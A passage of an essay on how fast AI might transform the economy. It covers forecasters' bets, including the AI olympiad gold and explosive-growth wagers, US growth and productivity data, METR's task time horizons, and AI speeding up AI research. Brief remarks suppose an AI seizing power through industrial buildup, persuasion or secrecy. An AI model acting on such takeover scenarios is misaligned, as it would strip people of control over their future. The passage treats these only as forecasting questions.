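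Christiano expects people and AI to complement each other substantially. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself be enough to make the takeoff clearly slow, because people would still have to do those tasks. A critic replied that firms gain so much from removing people entirely that the benefits of combining them with AI hardly matter. The critic added that, if persuaded otherwise, they would think a slow takeoff likely. Seeing whether teams of people and AI keep outperforming AI alone in offices and laboratories could therefore provide evidence about takeoff speed long before GDP changes.

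In the same model, suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that the first year in which it adds 5 percentage points to GDP growth is treated as the warning. If AI output triples every year, that year ends about 2.3 years before the first one-year doubling of GDP begins. The gap falls to about a year if AI output grows fivefold annually, and to four months if it grows tenfold. Delays in publishing GDP figures would shorten the warning time in all three cases. Growth might also slow at first, while firms pay to reorganise their work and wait for the benefits.

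### The best defence of GDP

GDP has advantages over less formal signs of a takeoff. It is public, and statisticians calculate it the same way whichever company is ahead. It is also hard to manipulate. An AI company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can add several percentage points to a country's growth only by selling something useful to many customers or helping other firms do so.

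GDP is also connected to power, because a larger economy can usually build more weapons, power stations and chip factories, and pay more soldiers and scientists. If an AI, or a government using one, tried to dominate the world by building a huge industrial base, the buildup would probably show up in GDP figures. GDP is less useful as a warning in Kokotajlo's examples, which mostly involve persuasion, secrecy or the use of existing industry.

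Trammell partly defends GDP as a measure of prosperity. He thinks it works well for comparing countries in the same year, or one country over time, but badly for comparing the different paths technology might take. He argues that if someone phoned from 2046 to say which of two possible futures had happened, we should often hope for the one in which GDP had grown more slowly. His argument is about prosperity rather than takeoff speed, but it is useful here too. GDP should be more reliable for an alarm, which compares a country with its own recent past, than for Christiano's definition, which sorts possible futures into fast and slow.

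GDP is much better at confirming that a transformation has begun than at ruling one out. Kokotajlo himself doubts that anything except AI could greatly speed up world growth over the next couple of decades, so a sustained rise to 15% a year would be strong evidence that a transformation had begun. Ordinary growth is harder to interpret. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the point of no return will come within two years, and then learn that growth is still normal. The table shows how far your estimate should fall, assuming that growth would certainly be normal if the point of no return were more than two years away.

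| Chance that growth would already have risen if the point of no return were that close | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |

Christiano would presumably put himself near the top of this table and Kokotajlo near the bottom. They could reasonably draw quite different conclusions from the same growth figures.

### The 2021 search for a bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find events to which they assigned different odds. This was difficult because both expected the next few years to look mostly ordinary. Yudkowsky described his own view as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

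Yudkowsky named three events he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was correct: the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect the last two either, but he was willing to bet on GDP growth. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided that automation caused it and both men found the accounting reasonable.

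The bet was flawed because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and then the money would be of little use to him. Christiano suggested a fix that he admitted was unsatisfying. The bet would pay out once four years of fast growth had clearly become impossible, for example if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

The sign in Yudkowsky's favour was an early gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano at first put the chance of this by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano then looked at past problems and found that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four. His final estimates, recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), were 8% for a gold medal and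 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano later set out strict conditions for conceding, in a comment preserved on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. It would get no partial credit, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems.

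In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The model scored 35 points out of 42, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score (*Google DeepMind’s Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad*, 2025). OpenAI's model got the same score. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

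Christiano had said in advance how much an AI gold should count. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted their forecasts equally should now trust Yudkowsky's about twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 10%, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also expected that an AI gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

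That seems a generous concession, for reasons Christiano gave. Companies had invested little in theorem-proving AI, which had little economic value, so the bet didn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields. He had never worked in the area, and both men had spent only a short time on their estimates. Christiano thought a fairly traditional theorem prover might win gold in an easy year, but that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. When he set out his conditions for conceding, he said public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021.

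The result is better evidence that AI improves quickly than that it improves in sudden jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, so the gold came sooner than Christiano expected but followed an intermediate stage. Neither company's model solved the last problem, which is usually the hardest, so his more confident prediction held that year. The result also doesn't show whether growth will accelerate before the point of no return, which was the more important disagreement.

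### Betting on growth itself

Other people have bet directly on growth. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett, who thinks explosive growth is reasonably likely, and Ted Sanders, who does not. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption in any year before 2043 exceeds 130% of its previous peak. The energy condition partly protects him against a boom that doesn't show up in GDP.

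In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan explains that he and Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI's risks, agreed instead to judge world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan would decide whether a large enough rise was plausible. This avoids the quirks of official statistics, but it leaves the decision to one of the bettors.

The largest of these wagers, made in August 2026, consists of three separate bets at the same odds. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, one side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

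| Expects the rise | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The terms exclude a rebound from a recession. GDP per person in some quarter has to be at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. If it fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 18%, but MacAskill's side would not win until GDP per person reached 115.

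The bettors agreed to count only humans in GDP per person, because if official statistics ever included AI systems in the population, the figure could fall even as output exploded. They use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and will settle as soon as one quarter qualifies. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions won't change the result. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide the bet.

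The bettors adjust the stakes for consumer price inflation but have set no money aside, so each relies on the others' reputations. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or related risks.

These rules make cheating or confusion unlikely, but they keep the weaknesses of GDP itself. Benefits from free services won't help MacAskill's side, and neither will rapid progress inside an AI company. The threshold is also high even by the AI industry's standards. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew attention to the company's extreme scenario, in which the US economy reaches $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that it sounded far-fetched. Annual GDP growth reaches about 15% in that scenario, but MacAskill's side might still narrowly lose, because GDP per person would rise slightly less than GDP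 if the population also grew.

The Marginal Revolution post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll. A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence against the view that AI will have modest effects on growth, but it wouldn't show whether the takeoff was gradual or sudden, since growth could pass 15% either way. If Moll's side wins, AI may have had modest effects, the explosion may be late, or people may have already passed the point of no return even though the robots haven't been deployed yet.

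The group of bettors may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and that Robin Hanson backed the opposite outcome. It put Moll's possible loss at $80,000 and his possible gain at $20,000, twice the amounts in the August terms, which would fit a second bet of the same size. Hanson's 2001 model has the economy eventually growing by about 40% a year, so someone can bet against 15% by 2033 and still think explosive growth is possible.

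## What growth and productivity figures show up to late 2026

Most bets on explosive growth will take years to settle, but we now have nearly four years of economic figures since ChatGPT's launch. The most useful come from the United States, where companies are spending enormous sums on AI and data centres. Growth there has stayed close to normal. GDP rose 2.1% in 2025, and in September the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3% for 2026, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian newswire report.

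### Growth by quarter

Quarterly growth has varied much more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) gives 3.8% for the second quarter of 2025 and 4.4% for the third. These are annual rates, meaning how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a full year. The latest figure is 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026, which means output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

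The table covers the four quarters since then. The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), except the 4.3%, which comes from The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The last column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and covers businesses outside farming.

| Quarter | GDP growth, first estimate | GDP growth, later estimate | Output per hour, change from a year earlier |
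|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 1.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Early 2026 (Q1) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Spring 2026 (Q2) | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Summer 2026 (Q3) | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Compounding the later estimates gives growth of about 2.4% over the year. This is approximate, because the 0.5% figure dates from April 2026 and the BEA revised its accounts in September.

The first estimates were off by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so one strong or weak quarter is poor evidence about AI. The summer revision came mainly from new figures for software prices, which raised the BEA's estimate of the amount of software that firms had bought. Consumer spending barely changed in October, so growth may have slowed again since the summer.

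Output per hour is a better guide to AI's effects than GDP, because GDP also rises when people work more hours. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the bottom of the 2.1% to 2.8% range that yearly growth has stayed in over the past two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated the latest figure before the upward revision to GDP. If all the output added by the revision came from businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, the figure would rise to about 2.4%, still within the range.

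Annual growth in output per hour has not risen steadily. It was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so it was fastest before AI use reached its present level. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is clearly higher than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no higher than the average since 1947.

### The computer boom of the 1990s

People who expect AI to raise productivity often compare the present with the 1990s, when productivity growth picked up years after computers had arrived in offices. The next table uses the longer-period averages for private businesses outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

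| Growth per year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Hours worked | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Output per hour | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Output grew much faster in the 1990s than it has since 2019, but output per hour grew equally fast in both periods. Nearly all the difference came from people working more hours. The 1990s average also combines some slow early years with faster later ones. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) dates the productivity revival to 1997–2005, so the 2.7% for 2000–2007 is probably a better benchmark for a computer boom. Recent growth has been about half a point slower.

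Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco point out that the boom of the 1990s was not visible in the figures when it began. They think the United States may be in the early stages of a similar one that "will only become clear in retrospect" (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 earnings calls between executives and investors. AI's slow effect on productivity fits a pattern about a century old, according to *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

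The comparison shows that weak productivity figures do not rule out a later boom. They are not evidence that one is coming either, because technologies that never raise productivity much also begin with weak figures. The 1990s are more useful as a guide to where gains might appear. Much of that decade's productivity revival came from retailers, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock, and less came from Silicon Valley. If AI follows the same course, the important evidence will come from ordinary firms that use it.

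### Why some counts credit AI with most of recent growth

Building data centres counts as investment in GDP, and several well-known figures suggest that this investment now accounts for most of America's growth. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attributed 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, earlier estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to an analysis in Mint.

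The widely reported figure of 65% comes from a short note in *The Daily Spark* by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok (2026) calculates that AI investment, mainly in software and computers, added about 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth over three quarters, which is 65% of the total growth of about 2%. The 2% matches the BEA's figures for the first three quarters of 2026 before the November revision. Slok warns that he has not subtracted imports, so the real boost is probably smaller.

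Imports matter because of how statisticians add up GDP:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP stays the same. Imports do not reduce American production. Statisticians subtract them because investment includes everything firms buy, wherever it was made, while GDP should include only what the country produces.

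Shares of growth are also misleading when they leave out imports, because they can add up to far more than 100%. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer spending added 2.5 points to growth, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). These add up to 3.8 points, but growth was 2.2%, mostly because imports are subtracted. By Slok's method, consumers were responsible for 114% of that growth, so a 65% share for AI does not mean that the rest of the economy supplied only 35%.

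### Furman's simulation

A better way to measure the effect of the data-centre boom is to estimate how large the economy would be without it. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) does this with FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Furman counts only the part of spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction that exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. That extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

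Furman assumes that companies import 75% of what they buy with this money. The share is close to 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction. About one percentage point of the 1.3% of GDP therefore goes abroad, which leaves roughly 0.3% for American producers. The model also includes indirect effects, such as new jobs leading to more spending and higher interest rates discouraging people from building houses. These effects nearly cancel out, so GDP ends up about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom.

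Rising share prices have had about as large an effect on GDP as the data centres. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT's launch, and households whose shares have gained value spend more. Together, data centres and share prices have raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. The GDP gain built up over slightly more than two years, so it averages around a quarter of a point of extra growth a year, or roughly a tenth of all growth.

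Slok's and Furman's figures of 1.3 measure different things. Slok's 1.3 points are a contribution to growth over three quarters and include software, much of which Americans write. Furman's 1.3% is how far yearly spending on equipment and buildings exceeds its old trend. Slok also doesn't consider what would have happened without AI. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, perhaps partly because AI has pushed up interest rates.

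Furman's result is therefore more useful for judging AI's effect on growth, though it comes from a single model. The result depends heavily on the import share, which he says could be even higher than 75%. It also deliberately leaves out productivity gains from AI. Furman believes these have begun, but calls the signs small and debatable.

Construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If companies spend $840 billion on data centres and equipment every year, roughly the present rate, that spending supports the level of GDP but adds nothing to its growth after the first year. Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* reports that investment by the largest data-centre companies is growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with 0.15% during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Spending could not grow that quickly for decades without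 coming to dominate the economy. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model suggests that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

Lasting growth therefore depends on what people do with the data centres. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. Additional capital contributed slightly more to growth in output per hour, at 0.9 points. The 2025 figures are preliminary, but they are more consistent with an economy that is adding equipment than with one that has found much better ways to work.

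### How much people use AI

Many people now use AI at work, but only for a small part of their working time. Mint cites a survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which 41% of American workers had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

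These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Studies in real workplaces find average gains of 15 to 30% on the work people do with AI. The share of hours with AI rose by 1.6 points, so the gain in output per hour is

1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24 points, to 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 points

Mint gives the same range, about 0.25 to 0.5 points over a year, but describes it as too high. The calculation assumes that people spend all the time they save on equally valuable work. In practice, some take longer breaks, and some spend time correcting poor AI work.

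The same method gives larger gains if AI use keeps spreading. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, economists expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030. Going from 5.7% to 24% over about five years would add between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points to annual growth, a noticeable improvement but far from explosive growth. However, the method only counts hours in which a person uses AI, so it would miss most of the output of AI systems that worked for days on their own.

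Use within firms is also limited. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was "already widespread but shallow". The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. This may be because new products take time to sell, or because executives overestimate the benefits of a tool they have just bought. In another study that Mint cites, executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

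In a review, Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, reach similar conclusions. They find that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use it only lightly or not at all. They also find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

AI's effect on prices is easier to see. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and some other components more expensive, and software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. AI would tend to push prices down if it were already making goods and services abundant, but so far the demand for things needed to build it has had the more visible effect.

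Carollo and colleagues also doubt that AI explains the recent rise in productivity growth, because most of that rise came before generative AI spread. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and expect most of the changes in work to come later. Their analysis, mostly finished in June 2026, does not cover the second half of the year.

### The productivity J-curve

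Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who developed GDP-B, thinks AI's productivity gains have started to appear. In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, summarised in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he pointed out that new figures had lowered estimated job growth by about 403,000, while GDP had apparently grown at a rate of 3.7% in late 2025. Because fewer workers were producing more, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade.

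He explains the delay with what he calls the productivity J-curve. When a major new technology arrives, firms have to train staff, redesign work and develop new products before they benefit. Much of this effort is investment, but statisticians don't count it as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later, tracing a J on a graph.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. The firm now produces 95 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. A year later, the redesign is finished, the five return to their old jobs and everyone produces 10% more than at the start. Output is now 110 units, so measured productivity has risen by 16% in a year, although it is only 10% higher than before the redesign began. Official figures therefore understate the gains at first and overstate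 them later.

The J-curve could hide some of AI's benefits, but only if firms moved a lot of labour into reorganisation. If the share of labour they devote to it rises from 2% to 3%, measured productivity growth is about one point lower that year. If the share then stays at 3%, the level of measured productivity remains lower, but growth is no longer affected. To hide a point of growth every year, firms would have to move another 1% of their labour into uncounted work every year. That seems unlikely given that executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, though technical staff may be doing much of the reorganising.

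The J-curve theory is also hard to test with productivity figures alone, because it fits both low growth, when firms are still investing, and high growth, once the benefits have arrived. Slok, who credits AI investment with much of GDP growth, wrote in February that there might be a J-curve for AI, or "Maybe not". He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

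Later data have weakened Brynjolfsson's case. The BEA estimated growth in late 2025 at 0.5% instead of 3.7%, partly because of a government shutdown. Official productivity growth for 2025 is now 2.3%, still well above the 1.4% average he used for the previous decade. He had said confirming a trend would take several more quarters. In the three quarters since, yearly productivity growth has been 2.8%, 2.3% and 2.1%.

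Other economists saw signs of an upturn in the spring. Imas had previously found no sign of AI in aggregate figures, but changed his view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data. The Productivity Institute estimated that trend growth in output per hour had reached 2.5% in the first quarter, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. Productivity has improved since the 2010s, and the evidence covers more than one good quarter. But the improvement need not come from AI. Stricter immigration policy, for example, has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. That raises the national average even if no worker produces more.

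Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI, so he has a business interest in the question, which is a reason to check his claims carefully. So far, the official figures neither confirm nor refute them.

### How the three positions have done

Yudkowsky's version of the sudden view fits this record well. He mainly expected growth to stay on trend until a superintelligence acted, and the 2.1% growth in 2025 is consistent with that. But this is weak evidence for his view, because anyone who expected AI to have no effect on growth would have predicted the same thing.

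Economists who expect modest effects made more precise forecasts. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast average growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. If growth in 2026 matches the Federal Reserve's forecast of 2.3%, the remaining three years will have to average 2.7% for their forecast to hold, so it looks slightly high so far, if anything. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year is too small to check, because statisticians routinely revise productivity figures by several times that amount.

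The growth figures so far fit worst with predictions that a gradual takeoff would be well under way by now. If world output grows by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. But a gradual takeoff could also begin later, and its early acceleration could easily be too small to see.

In Christiano's simple model, AI output triples every year, and two years before AI adds 2.4 points to growth, it adds only about 0.3. That is near the bottom of Mint's estimate for the past year. An effect now hidden by ordinary variation in the data could therefore be only four years from explosive growth. The tripling is an assumption, and bottlenecks could stop it at any stage. But if it happened, AI would roughly double American growth within two years, which should be visible even in rough early estimates.

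The figures for 2025 and 2026 should therefore change the odds only slightly. Suppose someone initially considered the sudden, gradual and modest views equally likely. Suppose they also thought near-trend growth in these years was 95% likely if either the sudden or the modest view was right, and 70% likely if the gradual view was right. Seeing that growth would lower their probability for the gradual view from 33% to 27% and raise each of the others to about 37%.

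AI has progressed much faster than these growth figures might suggest. As an example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. A proof like that adds almost nothing to GDP, so it is consistent with a forecast of modest growth, but it is evidence against basing that forecast on AI remaining weak at difficult intellectual work. Modest forecasts therefore depend more on slow adoption and on how much of the economy's work still needs people.

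## Other ways to measure the speed and impact of AI

American growth stayed near its usual rate in 2026 while AI models became far better at mathematics and programming. Tracking the technology itself requires more direct measures than GDP. Researchers test what models can do, monitor the pace of research at AI companies, add up AI sales and estimate how much human work AI could take over. Some economists look instead at the interest rates investors demand on loans lasting decades.

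### Task time horizons

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and records their times. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here is the time people need, used as a measure of difficulty. Models typically finish several times faster.

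The curve that METR (2026) fits amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be shorter than *h* by a factor of 4^(1/*b*). If *h* is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours when *b* is 1 and 2.5 hours when *b* is 0.5.

AI progress can also be measured by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, given as the time a person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in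 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

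The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much paid work. For the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

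OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses internal data to estimate how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those numbers gives the following time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
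|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a crude fit to two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly rose. The 50% horizon is only about an eighteenth of a working week.

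In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong data. He seems right about the level of the horizons, but whether they are also growing slowly depends on the reliability a task requires. A research team that can check results easily may accept 50% success.

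### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and a score for every AI model together from published results. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, and the index remains useful after models reach full marks on the easier tests.

The index's points have no natural unit, so a 10-point gain doesn't show how much more work a model can do, and two equal gains may have very different economic value. The index is most useful for spotting a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index, as quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of replotted charts. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year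 until then.

### The speed of research inside AI companies

That change of pace is the main public evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to staff, computing data and unreleased models' test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times.

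METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace of progress doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence can also be interpreted in other ways. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In dprkay's charts, a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, fits the data quite well. This matters for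 takeoff because AI that speeds up research keeps contributing to progress, whereas a jump from building a larger model may not happen again.

Anthropic's published estimates have risen quickly. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its technical document for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. People who can test only released models would therefore notice an acceleration late and underestimate it.

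Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August, the company believed it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

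Staff surveys give much larger numbers. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such gains hard to judge.

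Even if the 12-fold speedup is accurate, the company as a whole might work only twice as fast. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, their overall speed rises by a factor of 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed a related problem with counts of code. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, instant coding could at most double the code they produce. Any larger increase must include code they would not have bothered to write before, some of it worth little.

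Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's above-trend result to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

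Both statements can be true. AI could do a large part of the research while progress continues at its old pace, if each improvement takes more work than the last. "Factor" describes AI's share of the work, while an acceleration means that results come faster. The October report is better evidence about speed because it relies on a measured trend, while an executive's remark in an interview can't be checked against one. But a change in speed takes months to become visible in a trend, so a very recent change might not show up in the report.

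To reduce this kind of ambiguity, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for companies and governments to track. Some would show automation directly:

- computing power as a share of all research spending;
- how researchers divide their time;
- how many researchers a company employs;
- which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval.

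The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score is a direct measure of AI progress. Some researchers recommend combining measures because each can mislead. For example, computing's share of spending rises when AI replaces human researchers, but also when chips become more expensive.

According to figures published by OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, as much as a well-paid employee costs. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity does not prove faster scientific progress.

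METR's findings changed some forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", while a sceptic objected that METR's public report leaves out too much. A doubling of research speed is a large change, but it doesn't show that the returns parameter *r* is above 1, because progress could settle at twice the old pace. Several more measurements using the same models and tests would show whether the speed-up keeps growing.

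### AI revenue

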